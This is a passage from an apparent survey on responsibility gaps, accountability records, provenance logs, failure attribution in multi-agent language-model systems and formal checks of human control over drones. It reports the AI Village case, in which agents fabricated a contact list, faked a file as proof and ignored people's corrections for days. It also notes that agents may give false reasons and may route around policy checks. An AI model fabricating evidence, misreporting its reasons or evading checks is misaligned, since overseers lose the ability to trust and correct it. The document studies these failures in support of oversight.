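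Simpson and Müller argue that AI is no different from bridges, which sometimes collapse through nobody's fault. They think society should accept such failures if engineers make them as rare as technology allows and minimise the risk to each person. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci respond that this argument depends on knowing what counts as careful. Engineers have well-established standards for bridges, but people still disagree about what reasonable care requires for AI systems whose behaviour depends on several companies and their users.

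Königs also sets aside the problem of many hands by assuming that one engineer designs, builds, programs and operates the vehicle alone. He expects some of his conclusions to apply to groups, and they probably do when someone in the group was careless. But if each contributor's duty is limited to their own part, everyone can be careful and still have no incentive to check how the parts work together. Königs's reply therefore works best when somebody has a duty to check the whole system.

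Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects that a responsibility gap that bothers nobody makes no sense, given what the words mean. This is mostly a disagreement about terms. Königs had already noted that if "gap" meant a problematic absence of responsibility, he would say that gaps do not exist. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further than Königs and argues that some gaps are welcome. If a planner has enough food for only one of two starving villages, letting software choose might spare the planner a terrible burden. But the villagers could still reasonably ask who decided to leave the choice to software, and why there was food for only one village.

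In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2021) rejects the assumption that technology has created a responsibility gap, an assumption shared by those who want to halt AI and those who want to bridge the gap. He offers a forward-looking alternative, in which people take responsibility for correcting what went wrong. After the parcel is lost, for example, the agency could immediately make someone responsible for checking the age of every photograph, without first settling who deserves blame.

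This helps with active responsibility but may not satisfy a resident who has been hurt. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace much of the debate to an older disagreement about how much feelings such as resentment and gratitude matter to responsibility. If being responsible means being a fair target of resentment, a promise to improve is no substitute for that. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* considers whether people could take responsibility for harm simply by declaring that they do. A director could agree in this way to answer questions and pay compensation, but a declaration cannot make the director guilty of something that was nobody's fault.

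### A theorem about feedback loops

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to replace the philosophical argument with a mathematical one. They present a theorem that, in some human-agent collectives, no way of dividing responsibility among individuals can satisfy four axioms:

| Axiom | What it requires for each type of outcome |
|---|---|
| Attributability | Only agents that affected the outcome's probability have any responsibility for it |
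| Foreseeability bound | An agent's share is no greater than the probability of the outcome, given what the agent did and knew |
| Non-vacuity | At least one agent's share reaches a fixed minimum |
| Completeness | The shares add up to 1 |

The theorem applies to feedback loops that contain both people and artificial agents. In a loop of three agents, for example, a routing program proposes deliveries to a human coordinator, whose choices go to a program that forecasts demand. The forecasts then go back to the routing program.

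Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an artificial agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One is how often the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the other is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. An agent that scores 0.9 on the first and 0.89 on the second has an autonomy of about 0.8. The theorem uses the lowest autonomy of any artificial agent in such a loop.

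They also make three assumptions:

- Each artificial agent's behaviour is a mixture of following people's wishes and following its own policy.
- An agent can foresee an outcome to some degree if, and only if, it affects that outcome.
- The feedback dies down, so that the loop settles into a single stable state.

The second assumption is implausible as a general rule, because a villager can foresee a drone crash without affecting it. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that the assumption may need relaxing for agents that only monitor others.

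The proof has three steps. First, it picks an outcome that only the agents in the loop affect, so by attributability nobody else can have any responsibility for it. Next, it uses a lemma (a smaller result needed for the main one) that no agent in the loop can foresee this outcome with a probability above 1 − *a*, where *a* is the autonomy. The foreseeability bound then limits each agent's share to the same number. Finally, adding the limits for all *n* agents gives

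largest total that the agents can have = *n* × (1 − *a*)

Completeness requires a total of 1, which is impossible if *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*. The contradiction does not depend on the non-vacuity axiom.

With three agents, the threshold is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. At an autonomy of 0.8, each agent's share can be at most 0.2, so together they can have at most 0.6, and at least 0.4 belongs to nobody. So even if the theorem were correct, it would show only that some of the responsibility is left over in this case, not that nobody is responsible.

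In Tibebu and Shemtaga's examples, an invented medical system has an autonomy of 0.175 and a trading system has 0.621. Both are below the threshold for three agents. The trading system crosses it only when they raise its autonomy to 0.7, which leaves a tenth of the responsibility unassigned. They conclude that above the threshold, extra audits or oversight cannot solve this problem unless those measures make the agents less autonomous.

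### Testing the proof

The axioms can conflict even in a case with one person, no AI and no feedback loop. Suppose a planner rolls a die to decide which of six villages will get no food today, and the roll selects the fourth village. The planner knew the probability of this outcome was 1/6, so the foreseeability bound limits the planner's share of responsibility to 1/6. Nobody else affected the result, so completeness requires the planner's share to be 1. No division of responsibility can satisfy both axioms.

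Adding an artificial agent does not help. If a program tells the planner when to roll, its share is also at most 1/6, which leaves 4/6 unassigned. Yet Tibebu and Shemtaga claim that systems without such loops can always satisfy all four axioms, however autonomous their agents are. Their method for dividing responsibility in such cases works only if the agents' probabilities of foreseeing the outcome add up to at least 1. They try to justify this with a legal test for causation, under which an act counts as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the harm. The die example passes that test, but its agents' probabilities still add up to less than 1.

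Most people would hold the planner fully responsible for leaving a village's food to chance. The foreseeability bound is mistaken because it limits responsibility for a harm to the probability of that harm. Tibebu and Shemtaga support the bound with a principle from the law of damages, that liability should depend on how likely it is that the defendant caused the harm. But the probability that someone caused a harm is different from the probability that the harm would occur. The planner certainly caused the fourth village to lose its food, even though the chance of that result was only 1/6.

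The lemma about foresight has a separate fault, because people can foresee a common outcome without knowing what the autonomous agents will do. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that agents in the loop have limited information about this, and infer that they must give the outcome a low probability. Suppose that in the loop of three, at least one parcel is late on 95 days out of 100. A coordinator who knows nothing about today's plans can still give this a probability of 95%, while the lemma allows at most 20%. If all three agents know the record, their limits add up to 2.85 instead of 0.6. With an autonomy of 1, the lemma would imply that every agent must give late parcels a probability of zero, although they occur almost every day.

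An inequality in the paper's appendix accounts for how likely the outcome is anyway, but the lemma leaves this term out. A longer proof in the appendix does not repair the mistake, because it assumes that others can never correctly predict the part of an agent's behaviour they have no information about. Someone who guesses which of two equally likely routes a program will choose is right half the time.

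The theorem could be defended by choosing a rare outcome, such as a collision that happens once in 1,000 flights, but its threshold of 1 − 1/*n* would then have no special significance. If the three agents know only the collision rate, their limits add up to 0.003, and the axioms conflict. They conflict because the collision is rare and hard to predict, so the same could happen with agents that have almost no autonomy, if collisions depend on gusts of wind.

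The threshold also has the odd consequence that adding agents would make responsibility easier to assign. At an autonomy of 0.8, a loop of three agents leaves 0.4 of the responsibility unassigned, but in a loop of five the agents' limits add up to exactly 1 and the contradiction disappears. This happens because the proof adds the agents' probabilities of foreseeing the same event, although five people who each see a 20% chance of a collision do not together foresee it with certainty.

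Tibebu and Shemtaga also tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated collectives, and all of them behaved as predicted. This result does not support the theorem, because the simulation calculated the unassigned responsibility with the theorem's own formula. They acknowledge that the experiments check only whether the model is internally consistent.

A simpler result still holds. If responsibility cannot exceed foresight, and the foresight of everyone who affected an outcome adds up to less than 1, some responsibility must remain unassigned. But this applies to dice and the weather as much as to AI. It gives no reason to think that responsibility disappears at a particular level of autonomy or that audits become useless there.

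It does force a choice between the axioms. One option is to give up completeness and attribute part of the outcome to chance, as Mu and Najib did with the icy junction. Another is to replace the foreseeability bound with a test of whether people could have foreseen the risk and reasonably reduced it, which would make the planner with the die fully responsible.

Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest a third option, holding groups responsible as well as individuals. They accept that the contradiction disappears if the requirement to have affected the outcome applies only to the group as a whole. Courts already do something similar when several defendants cause a harm that can't be divided among them, by making each defendant liable for all of it. The victim can then recover the full amount from any one of them, and the defendants can dispute among themselves who was at fault.

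## Accountability: giving reasons, keeping records and correcting faults

When a court makes every defendant liable for the full harm, the victim gets paid but may still not know what went wrong or whether it will happen again. Finding out requires accountability, a relation in which one party must explain its conduct to another, who may judge it and demand a remedy. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) reviews how different disciplines use the word. Most accounts share these elements, although one survey it cites found 113 different conceptions in 217 articles about non-governmental organisations alone.

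### A relation with two parties

Accountability links an account-giver and an account-taker within a limited domain. A relief agency can question an operator about yesterday's flights, but not about their holidays. The account-taker also needs some power to act on the answers. Cranefield and Oren cite Jonathan Fox, who studies public institutions and distinguishes three situations. An organisation that only publishes information is transparent. If it must also answer questions, it has a soft form of accountability. Full accountability requires that someone can impose sanctions or obtain compensation.

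People can be responsible for something without being accountable for it. Someone who leaves a bus seat empty may help to cause a marriage if two people meet because of it, but nobody can demand an explanation. Conversely, a manager may have to account for a crash that a subordinate caused.

Cranefield and Oren adopt three phases from research on public administration. Applied to the parcel that landed in floodwater, they might go as follows:

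1. **Information.** The operator reports having changed the drone's route to avoid other traffic.
2. **Debate.** The agency asks why the operator did not check the water level. The operator replies that the screen doesn't show it.
3. **Judgement.** The agency decides that the operator acted reasonably, and chooses a remedy.

There are four kinds of remedy. Redress corrects the error, for example by sending another parcel. Sanctions penalise whoever is at fault. Compensation pays for the damage. A guarantee of non-repetition changes the system, for example by adding water levels to the operators' screens. The agency can provide every remedy except sanctions even if it finds nobody at fault, so accountability is still useful when there is a responsibility gap.

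### Agents that give and demand accounts

Researchers have mostly treated software as an object of accountability, whose behaviour people record, explain and restrict. Cranefield and Oren ask what an agent would need to take part in accountability itself, as an account-giver or an account-taker. An account-giver would have to decide what to record before anyone asks, choose what to disclose and answer follow-up questions. An account-taker would have to decide when to question another agent, judge the answers and select a remedy. They focus mainly on open systems, where agents from different organisations meet and no single designer has fixed how they should interact.

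In their invented example, several countries send robots to the site of an earthquake. A supply robot gives way to a rescue robot, meets an obstacle that is not on its map and arrives hours late, by which time the wounded are much worse. The human operator asks the supply robot why it took that route and the rescue robot why it was in the way. The operator then asks why the supply robot did not request a new mapping flight. It replies that its rules allow this only if the map is at least a day old, and the map was two hours old.

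The operator lowers the limit to one hour for earthquakes, sends a large drone with the urgent supplies and tells the mapping drones to postpone their maintenance so that they can fly more often. The next day, a mapping drone crashes because its battery check did not allow for the cold. The operator makes every drone take temperature into account. A few days later, several mapping drones break down because of the postponed maintenance. This time the operator has to give an account to a supervisor, who finds that the operator never consulted a technician. The supervisor makes it compulsory to do so.

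The questions lead to useful changes because the supply robot can state the rule that stopped it from requesting a flight. A language-model agent, however, may give a reason that isn't the real one. The example also shows that fixing one fault can cause another, so somebody has to check the effects of each fix.

No robot in the story demands an account from anyone. *POIROT* (2026) comes closer to this by having agents audit failures in their own system without seeing the correct result. But software can't take over every part of an accountability relation. A robot has no money for compensation, and a sanction changes its behaviour only if its designers made it avoid sanctions. Cranefield and Oren expect rational agents to put more effort into goals they are accountable for. That may be true of an agent that maximises a score that includes penalties, but a language-model agent that keeps no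 memory of the inquiry will not learn from it. For most current agents, redress and changes to the system are therefore more practical remedies than punishment.

Cranefield and Oren set out research problems and do not report a working system. Several of the problems concern judgements that people make every day:

- **What counts as a failure.** A taxi driver who promises a journey of 20 to 30 minutes and takes 25 has nothing to explain, even if 20 was possible. Agents need thresholds for acceptable performance, and a way to revise them as conditions change.
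- **When bad luck is an excuse.** A council may build drains for the worst storm in 20 years but not the worst in 100. It can defend this after a flood if other councils do the same. An agent would need a model of best practice and of how it changes.
- **What to tell.** A complete record overwhelms most people, so the agent has to summarise it. The account-taker must then be able to ask for details and pose "what if" questions.
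- **When to ask.** If the taxi takes 31 minutes, a complaint is probably not worth the trouble unless the passenger misses an expensive flight.

They suggest testing agents in a simulated rescue that gradually gets harder, to see whether inquiries and remedies maintain the team's performance. This would be a better test than asking whether the agents' accounts sound convincing.

### Provenance graphs

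An agent can give a reliable account of a past decision only if the system kept the necessary records. Ramchurn and colleagues discuss provenance tracking, which records where each piece of data and each decision came from. PROV, a widely used standard for such records, uses a graph of things (such as a photograph), activities (such as labelling it) and the agents that carry them out. Arrows point from each thing to what it came from.

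The graph for the lost parcel would grow as the operation proceeds:

1. A drone photographs the field at 9:00. The photograph points to the flight that produced it, and the flight points to the drone.
2. Vision software and a volunteer label the photograph "open field". The label points to the labelling activity, which points to the photograph, the software and the volunteer.
3. The planners choose the field. Their choice points to the label.
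4. The planning software assigns a drone to the delivery. The assignment points to the planners' choice and to the drones' positions at the time.
5. An operator changes the route. The new route points to the assignment and to a warning about other traffic.
6. The drone drops the parcel at 15:00. The drop points to the new route.

The arrows form a directed acyclic graph, which means that each one points to something earlier and following them never leads back to the start. An investigator starts at the drop and follows the arrows back to the photograph. If the flood warning came at 11:00, a program can detect that the photograph was too old. It can then follow the arrows in reverse to find other planned drops that depend on photographs from before 11:00, so that the agency can cancel them.

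The graph records that the planners used the label, but it does not determine who was at fault. Whether the planners should have asked about the label's age depends on their duties. The graph also omits anything that nobody recorded, such as a remark between two planners.

Ramchurn and colleagues warn that the analysis quickly breaks down in large systems that produce a lot of data every second. If each of David's 1,000 drones records its position once a second, the graph gains 3.6 million entries an hour. If every item depends on three earlier ones, going back ten steps can lead to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, items. Software that learns makes the problem worse, because a label depends on the vision model and the model depends on all the images used to train it. Some of the records may also be in other companies' private databases.

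Summaries make the graph easier to read, but they can hide the error. If a summary merges a volunteer's two hundred labels into one box, nobody can use it to find the bad label. Ramchurn and colleagues want summaries that still lead back to the root cause and that people and machines can question. Otherwise, the summary adds another layer that nobody understands and more work for the people who manage the system. The relief agency may find it more practical to keep the full graph and have a program answer narrow questions, such as which drops rely on a photograph older than the last flood warning.

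### Logs that leave out who delegated

Records of language-model agents often have a more basic fault, which is that they don't show on whose behalf an agent acted. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent A that gives a task to an agent B. B uses another company's add-on, which calls an outside service and receives sensitive data. The log records B's call, but not that A started the task or that B's add-on was selected while the system was running.

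Nian and colleagues propose two measures of this problem. Both use the chain of responsibility for an action, which runs from the agent that acted back to the person who started the task:

attribution completeness = actions whose whole chain the log reveals ÷ all relevant actions

chain depth = total links recovered ÷ all relevant actions

Each agent or person in the chain counts as one link. The investigator counts back from the agent that acted and stops at the first gap. Suppose the relief operation's log covers four actions:

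| Action | True chain | Names in the log | Links recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographing a field | Drone 4, mapping software, coordinator | All three | 3 of 3 |
| Dropping a parcel | Drone 7, planning software, orchestrator, coordinator | Drone 7, coordinator | 1 of 4 |
| Changing a route | Drone 9, operator | Both | 2 of 2 |
| Looking up residents' addresses | Map service, routing agent, orchestrator, coordinator | Map service, routing agent | 2 of 4 |

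The log shows the whole chain for two of the four actions, so attribution completeness is 50%. The chain depth is (3 + 1 + 2 + 2) ÷ 4 = 2, while the true chains average 3.25 links. A depth of 2 would be perfect if every chain had two links, so engineers need to know the true chains to interpret the depth. They usually know them only in a test.

The measures also treat all gaps alike. The agency can find the coordinator's name in the parcel log, so it knows whom to question. From the address search log, it can recover more links but no person's name. An agency should therefore also measure how many actions it can trace to a named person. When several agents jointly cause an outcome, as in the mountain pass case, Nian and colleagues replace the chain with a network of who influenced whom.

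A missing field can make a rule impossible to check, however long the log is. If the agency forbids drops at sites that nobody has photographed since the last flood warning, but the log omits the times of the photographs, an auditor can't tell from it whether a drop broke the rule. Auditors also need a record of failed attempts. A policy check may block the first version of an agent's email, and the agent may then send another version with a person's approval. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or found a way around the check.

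The account-taker must also be able to trust that nobody has altered the log. Nian and colleagues rank protection on four levels. At the lowest, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At the second, the system only allows additions. At the third, each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so an altered entry no longer matches its fingerprint. At the highest, digital signatures let outsiders check the log without trusting the company that kept it. Signing an old log does not protect against changes made before it was signed.

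Such records need not slow agents down much. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it happens and stores a signed record. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a language model typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond. It wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. However, it recorded only the agent that made the call and its session, not the full chain of delegation. The researchers evaluated tools they had built themselves and have not yet carried out a complete audit of a working system.

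### Finding the step that caused a failure

Even with a complete log, someone still has to work out which mistake caused a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Who&When benchmark, a collection of 184 failures from 127 systems of language-model agents. For each failure, three experts looked for the decisive error, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. This took them 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers and settled these by discussion.

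Zhang and colleagues then tested three ways of having GPT-4o find the mistake in a log: reading the whole log at once, reading it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly choosing which half contained the mistake. Reading the whole log was best for identifying the agent that made the mistake, with an accuracy of 53.5%. Reading step by step was best for identifying the exact step, but was right only 14.2% of the time. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, accuracy for the step fell almost to zero with all three methods.

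Results have improved since then. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and works backwards through the log. It looks for places where one agent hands work to another or where a number, name or quotation reappears. It then selects the steps that these clues connect and asks a model to find the decisive error among them. In effect, this reconstructs part of a provenance graph that nobody recorded.

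| Test | Method and model | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Best simple methods, GPT-4o (2025) | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When | CoLFA, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Who&When | CoLFA, GLM-5.3-Flash | 66.3% | 46.7% |
| LongRCA | CoLFA, GLM-5.3-Flash | 52.3% | 23.6% |

Progress on Who&When is smaller than it appears in the table. Luo and colleagues always gave the model the correct answer to the original task, while the 2025 figures average the results with and without it. They also combined all the failures, whereas the earlier average gave a smaller set of mostly longer logs as much weight as the rest. Calculated the newer way, the best 2025 method's accuracy in finding the right step would have been about 20%. Accuracy has more than doubled since then, but the program still picks the wrong step in over half of cases.

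Better models alone are not enough to find the step where an error occurred. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 read whole logs at once, it found the right step in only two of the 58 failures from Magentic-One, the one hand-built system in the benchmark. The 1,140 logs in LongRCA average 156 steps and are closer to what an investigator of a long operation would face. The models tested on LongRCA did not receive the correct answers. Even with CoLFA, fewer than a quarter of their choices were exactly right, and about 36% were within five steps of the error.

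In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) try to separate the original error from later steps that only pass it on. They also look for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. They report gains of 3.45 and 4.40 percentage points over the previous best results on the two parts of Who&When. Their method asks a model whether correcting a step would have made the task succeed, but does not rerun the task to check.

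Near misses can still help an investigator. *DeFA* (2026) reports that the step-by-step method came within three steps of the error about 60% of the time on Who&When. But many of those logs have no more than ten steps, so three steps either way can cover most of the log. More convincingly, all three of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly identified the agent that most often made the decisive error across many runs of Magentic-One, so engineers can know where to start even if individual verdicts are unreliable.

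High scores on some newer benchmarks may mean little. Researchers made each of the 12,326 failures in Who&When Pro by inserting one error into a successful run (*ReCast*, 2026). This establishes the cause more firmly than expert opinion does. However, Xu and Gao found in *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) that the inserted error could leave clues to its location. In the 311 runs of one system, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped at the inserted error. A program that picked the last step with reasoning was right 99.7% of the time, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4.1, which read the log.

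Models trained on these runs scored at least 99.7%, but they had learned to depend on where the reasoning stopped. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while untrained models lost at most nine. On another benchmark, blaming every agent scored 49.2% under a lenient measure, almost as high as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When only the exact set of faulty agents counted as correct, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

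The definition of a decisive error does not cover every failure. When all ten drones flew to the same shelter, no single drone made a decisive error, because redirecting one would not have been enough. A program that must always name one agent and one step would wrongly attribute the fleet's coordination fault to a single drone. For now, such programs can help people decide where to look first, but a sanction needs better evidence.

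### What agents report about their own responsibility

People holding agents to account can also ask them who was responsible. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the answers match how agents behave, using a game in which players look for food at one of nine places. More distant places have more food but a higher risk of attack by a predator. Each agent played alone, then with a partner. The pair went to the midpoint of their two choices and shared the result, and each agent then stated how much of the credit or blame was its own.

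The experiment used 800 agents running on Llama-3.3-70B, with instructions that made them cautious, neutral or bold. Okada and colleagues compared them with 764 people who had played the same game. Both groups moved towards their partners' choices. Both also took more credit for successes than blame for failures, though the difference was smaller for agents (0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.08 for people).

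The researchers used the players' choices to estimate how much each player cared about the partner's result. People who cared more tended to be less self-serving when they assigned credit and blame, with a correlation of −0.25. For agents, the correlation was −0.15, and it shrank to −0.04, statistically indistinguishable from zero, after the researchers accounted for how far apart the partners' choices were. An agent's judgement of its own responsibility was therefore almost useless for predicting how willing it was to compromise. Okada and colleagues warn that oversight based on such judgements alone could be misleading.

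Even for people, a correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation, so human statements were a weak guide too. The agents all ran on one older model and played only with each other, and newer models may behave differently. The players also divided responsibility without explaining their choices, so the experiment does not test whether agents give true reasons. But it is a good reason to keep an inquiry open after an agent accepts blame. If the planning software produces a statement that it should have checked a photograph's age, engineers still need to run it on old photographs to see whether it checks their age.

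### The costs of accountability

Good records contain a lot of information about people. To explain the lost parcel, an agency might log how long the volunteer looked at each image, every command the operator gave and the residents' addresses. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that full records can conflict with privacy laws that require organisations to collect no more data than they need, but they do not settle how to resolve this. An agency that deletes the volunteer's working times can no longer find out whether the volunteer was rushed. It could replace names with code numbers, store the key separately and delete the records after a fixed period. When an agent works for several clients, the explanation it gives one client may also reveal another's business.

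Accountability can also make people defensive. Cranefield and Oren cite research suggesting that people who expect to answer for their actions become more wary of change and take fewer risks. An operator might refuse every doubtful drop because losing a parcel leads to an inquiry but leaving a village without a delivery does not. Cranefield and Oren attribute this problem to human psychology and expect rational software agents to avoid it. That seems too optimistic, because an agent designed to minimise sanctions would refuse the same drops if only lost parcels led to sanctions. The agency has to ask about missed deliveries as well, whether a person or a program made the decision.

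Inquiries tend to add new rules. In the earthquake example, every drone had to adopt the new battery check, although perhaps only those from warm countries needed it. Cranefield and Oren compare this to universities, where staff complain that they must submit more and more documents for approval. They want remedies that apply only to the agents that need them. An agency could also give each new rule an expiry date, so that someone has to decide whether it is still worth the effort.

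Records are of little use if nobody reads them. People have trouble finding errors even in a single agent's trace, and programs that search longer logs are often wrong. The agency could have software check every flight against a few precise rules, such as the maximum age of a photograph, and ask people to investigate only breaches and serious harm. It should also examine a few ordinary flights at random, because the rules will not cover every way a delivery can go wrong.

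## Responsibility as a design requirement

An agency can examine a flight afterwards only if its engineers built a log, and an operator can halt a bad delivery only if they built a stop command. Many researchers therefore want responsibility to be a design requirement, which engineers can check before anyone depends on the system. The argument has three premises:

1. Some serious harms arise from the way agents and people interact, so checking each agent separately does not prevent them.
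2. Rules that an organisation adopts after deployment cannot restore information the system never recorded, or stopping points it never had.
3. Designers can work out in advance what information and stopping points people will need.

If these are true, designers should specify the information and stopping points and check them during design.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, describes a case that supports the claim about interaction. In a public experiment called the AI Village, four language-model agents were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and the other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. They spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told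 them it didn't exist.

Many failures begin with a single agent. In one study the institute cites, poor coordination accounted for only about a third of failures in multi-agent systems. In another, a flawed plan from the first of three agents was the strongest predictor of failure. Engineers should therefore keep testing agents one at a time. But the later agents in that study corrected only a small fraction of the early mistakes, so one agent's error can still affect the whole team.

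The claim about late rules seems too strong for software, because a company can add a log or a stop command with an update. But an update can't recover data that nobody recorded before the first accident, and a drone without a radio receiver needs new hardware to receive a stop command. Updates are also harder when no single organisation controls the system. The Gradient Institute warns that shared infrastructure for open networks of agents, such as a way to halt agents across platforms, is cheaper to build early and may be impossible to add later.

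The premise about what designers can work out is the weakest, because nobody can see emergent behaviour by looking at a single agent's design. *Engineering the Next Generation of Multi-Agent Systems*, by Rodriguez, Bairy and colleagues, describes a 2025 workshop where participants gave modelling the environment more votes than any other open challenge. But designers don't have to predict every accident. They could have known that someone should be able to see all the drones and order them to move, even without foreseeing the blocked mountain pass. They are less likely to get specific rules right the first time, so people must be able to revise those rules. Rodriguez and colleagues also argue that responsible AI takes more than "add-on" features, and that more capable language models won't fix existing engineering problems on their own.

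### From a value to a test

Engineers can test a value such as human control only after turning it into a norm (a rule stating what agents must, may or must not do) and then turning that norm into something a program or a trial can check.

| Stage | Result for the relief drones |
|---|---|
| Value | An operator can always halt a delivery |
| Norm | From take-off until the drop, each drone must have a named operator on duty. If the operator sends a stop command, the drone must keep its parcel and fly to a safe waiting point |
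| Logical formulas | AG(carrying → EX stop) and AG(stop → AX held) |
| Test | Operators send stop commands at random moments in 300 flights, and engineers check that every drone keeps its parcel and responds within two seconds |

In the formulas, AG means "in every state the system can reach", EX means "in at least one possible next state" and AX means "in every possible next state". The arrow means "if … then". AG(carrying → EX stop) requires that whenever a drone is carrying a parcel, its operator can send a stop command. AG(stop → AX held) requires that after a stop command, the drone still holds the parcel in the next state.

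Engineers need both formulas because a system with a broken stop button would still satisfy AG(stop → AX held). Nobody could send a stop command in that system, so the formula could never be violated.

Writing the formulas also exposes a problem with the original value. A drone that flies behind a hill loses radio contact, so its operator cannot halt the delivery at that moment and AG(carrying → EX stop) is false. The agency could limit that formula to drones in contact and add another:

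AG(no contact → AX held)

The agency can promise that a drone won't drop its parcel while its operator is unable to stop it, but it can no longer promise that an operator can always halt a delivery.

The formulas do not specify how much time passes between states, which could be a tenth of a second or a minute, so engineers need trials to measure it. If all 300 stop commands in a trial work within two seconds, the agency can be about 95% confident that less than 1% of commands would fail or take longer. This applies only in conditions like those of the trial, so 300 flights in calm weather would provide little evidence of how the command works in a storm.

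The norm in the table also gives the stop command only to the operator, so a villager who sees children running onto the landing site can't use it. An engineer could write formulas for either arrangement, but the agency should decide which one to use with the people under the flight path.

### Model checking a team of people and drones

In the talk *Towards Responsible Human-Agent Collectives*, Ramchurn (2018) gave an example of a control dilemma for drones, whether to let the user fly, and noted that there were no metrics for responsible AI. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn (2023) then applied model checking to such dilemmas in *Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives*. Model checking automatically searches all states of a formal model to check whether a stated property always holds. If it does not, the program produces a counterexample, a sequence of steps that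 leads to the violation.

The model has 11 agents. Two teams operate a total of three drones in shared airspace over a disaster area. Bronze commanders watch the video from individual drones and can fly them manually, silver commanders direct each team from a base, and planning software assigns routes. Another agent represents environmental conditions such as wind and rain.

Each agent has a list of states, the actions it may take in each state, and rules for moving to another state. For example, a drone flying to its target moves to the state "above safe altitude" if it climbs over 500 feet. The rules can also depend on what other agents do, which is how the model represents interaction.

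Abeywickrama and Ramchurn wrote 31 formulas for the model to satisfy. They cover several kinds of property:

- **Safety.** If wind, rain or poor visibility makes flying risky, the drones stay on the ground.
- **Control.** If a drone loses contact, the silver commander stops the other drone in the team.
- **Knowledge.** When a drone is avoiding an emergency, its bronze commander knows that manual control is unavailable.

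In the technical sense used here, a commander "knows" something if it is true in every state of the whole system that fits what the commander can observe. A real commander, however, may have the warning on the screen and not notice it.

The program MCMAS took 9.5 seconds to check the 31 formulas on a model with about 7 × 10³⁸ reachable states. Testing those states one by one at a billion a second would take more than 10²² years. MCMAS is faster because it represents large sets of states compactly instead of listing them.

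For ethical dilemmas, the engineer gives each possible consequence a utility, a number that is negative if the consequence is harmful. The drone then follows either the utilitarian principle, which allows only the action with the highest utility, or the do-no-harm principle, which allows any action whose utility is not negative. A drone that has lost contact can wait, crash into an empty field, or hit property, another aircraft, animals or people. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn treat a very long wait as a risk to others, so the utilitarian drone damages itself instead.

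The two principles can give different results. In another case, a drone above a packed football stadium is about to run out of power, and can either crash into the crowd or climb and hit a small passenger aircraft. If both consequences have negative utilities, the do-no-harm principle permits neither action, even though the drone cannot stay in the air. The utilitarian principle always permits at least one action, but which one depends entirely on the utilities the engineer assigns. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn recommend basing these on safety regulations and codes of conduct, which reduces personal bias but does not settle whether hitting the crowd or the aircraft is worse.

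The dilemma about letting the user fly is more relevant to human control. A bronze commander may ask to fly a drone by hand, but the drone refuses if it is avoiding an emergency or its battery is too low. Refusing makes sense if the drone can dodge another aircraft faster than a person can. But if a sensor wrongly reports a low battery, the commander cannot take over when human judgement is most needed. Model checking can confirm that the refusal works as the engineers intended, but not that they were right to include it. The published formula for manual control also omits the exception for emergencies, which appears only in the model's rules for changing state, so someone who reviewed only the formulas could miss it.

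A counterexample also needs interpretation. In one dilemma, a failing drone can crash into either the team's own hangar or a public car park, and it must ask the silver commander for permission to hit the hangar. MCMAS reported a violation because the commander in the model refused. A commander is entitled to refuse, so the counterexample showed a human choice rather than a malfunction. It also showed that the refusal sends the drone into the car park, putting other people's property at risk instead of the team's.

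Abeywickrama and Ramchurn describe several limits of their method. The engineer must know the consequences of every action in advance, and each action can have only one consequence. The engineer also has to judge whether the model resolved the dilemmas correctly, because there is no independent measure. The researchers have not yet tested the method with users or real drones. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables in the model.

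### Checking a system while it runs

A real system may behave differently from its model. Runtime verification compares the running system's behaviour with a formal rule. It needs far less computation than model checking because it checks only one sequence of events, but it can't show that other sequences would be safe.

Engelmann, Panisson and colleagues (2022), in *RV4JaCa*, built a monitor for software that helps people allocate hospital beds. The user talks to an assistant agent, which consults other agents to check a proposed allocation or suggest a better one. A program copies every message between the agents to the monitor, which checks whether it follows the permitted order. If a message breaks the order, another agent warns those involved. Under one rule, the user must not change the subject while the agents are checking an allocation.

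That rule needs an exception, because a nurse with a sudden emergency may have good reason to abandon the earlier question. A warning after the event is enough only when people can undo the mistake, so the relief agency's monitor would have to check each drop command before the drone carried it out. Its designers would also have to decide what the drones should do if the monitor stopped working.

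### Agents that reason about their own responsibilities

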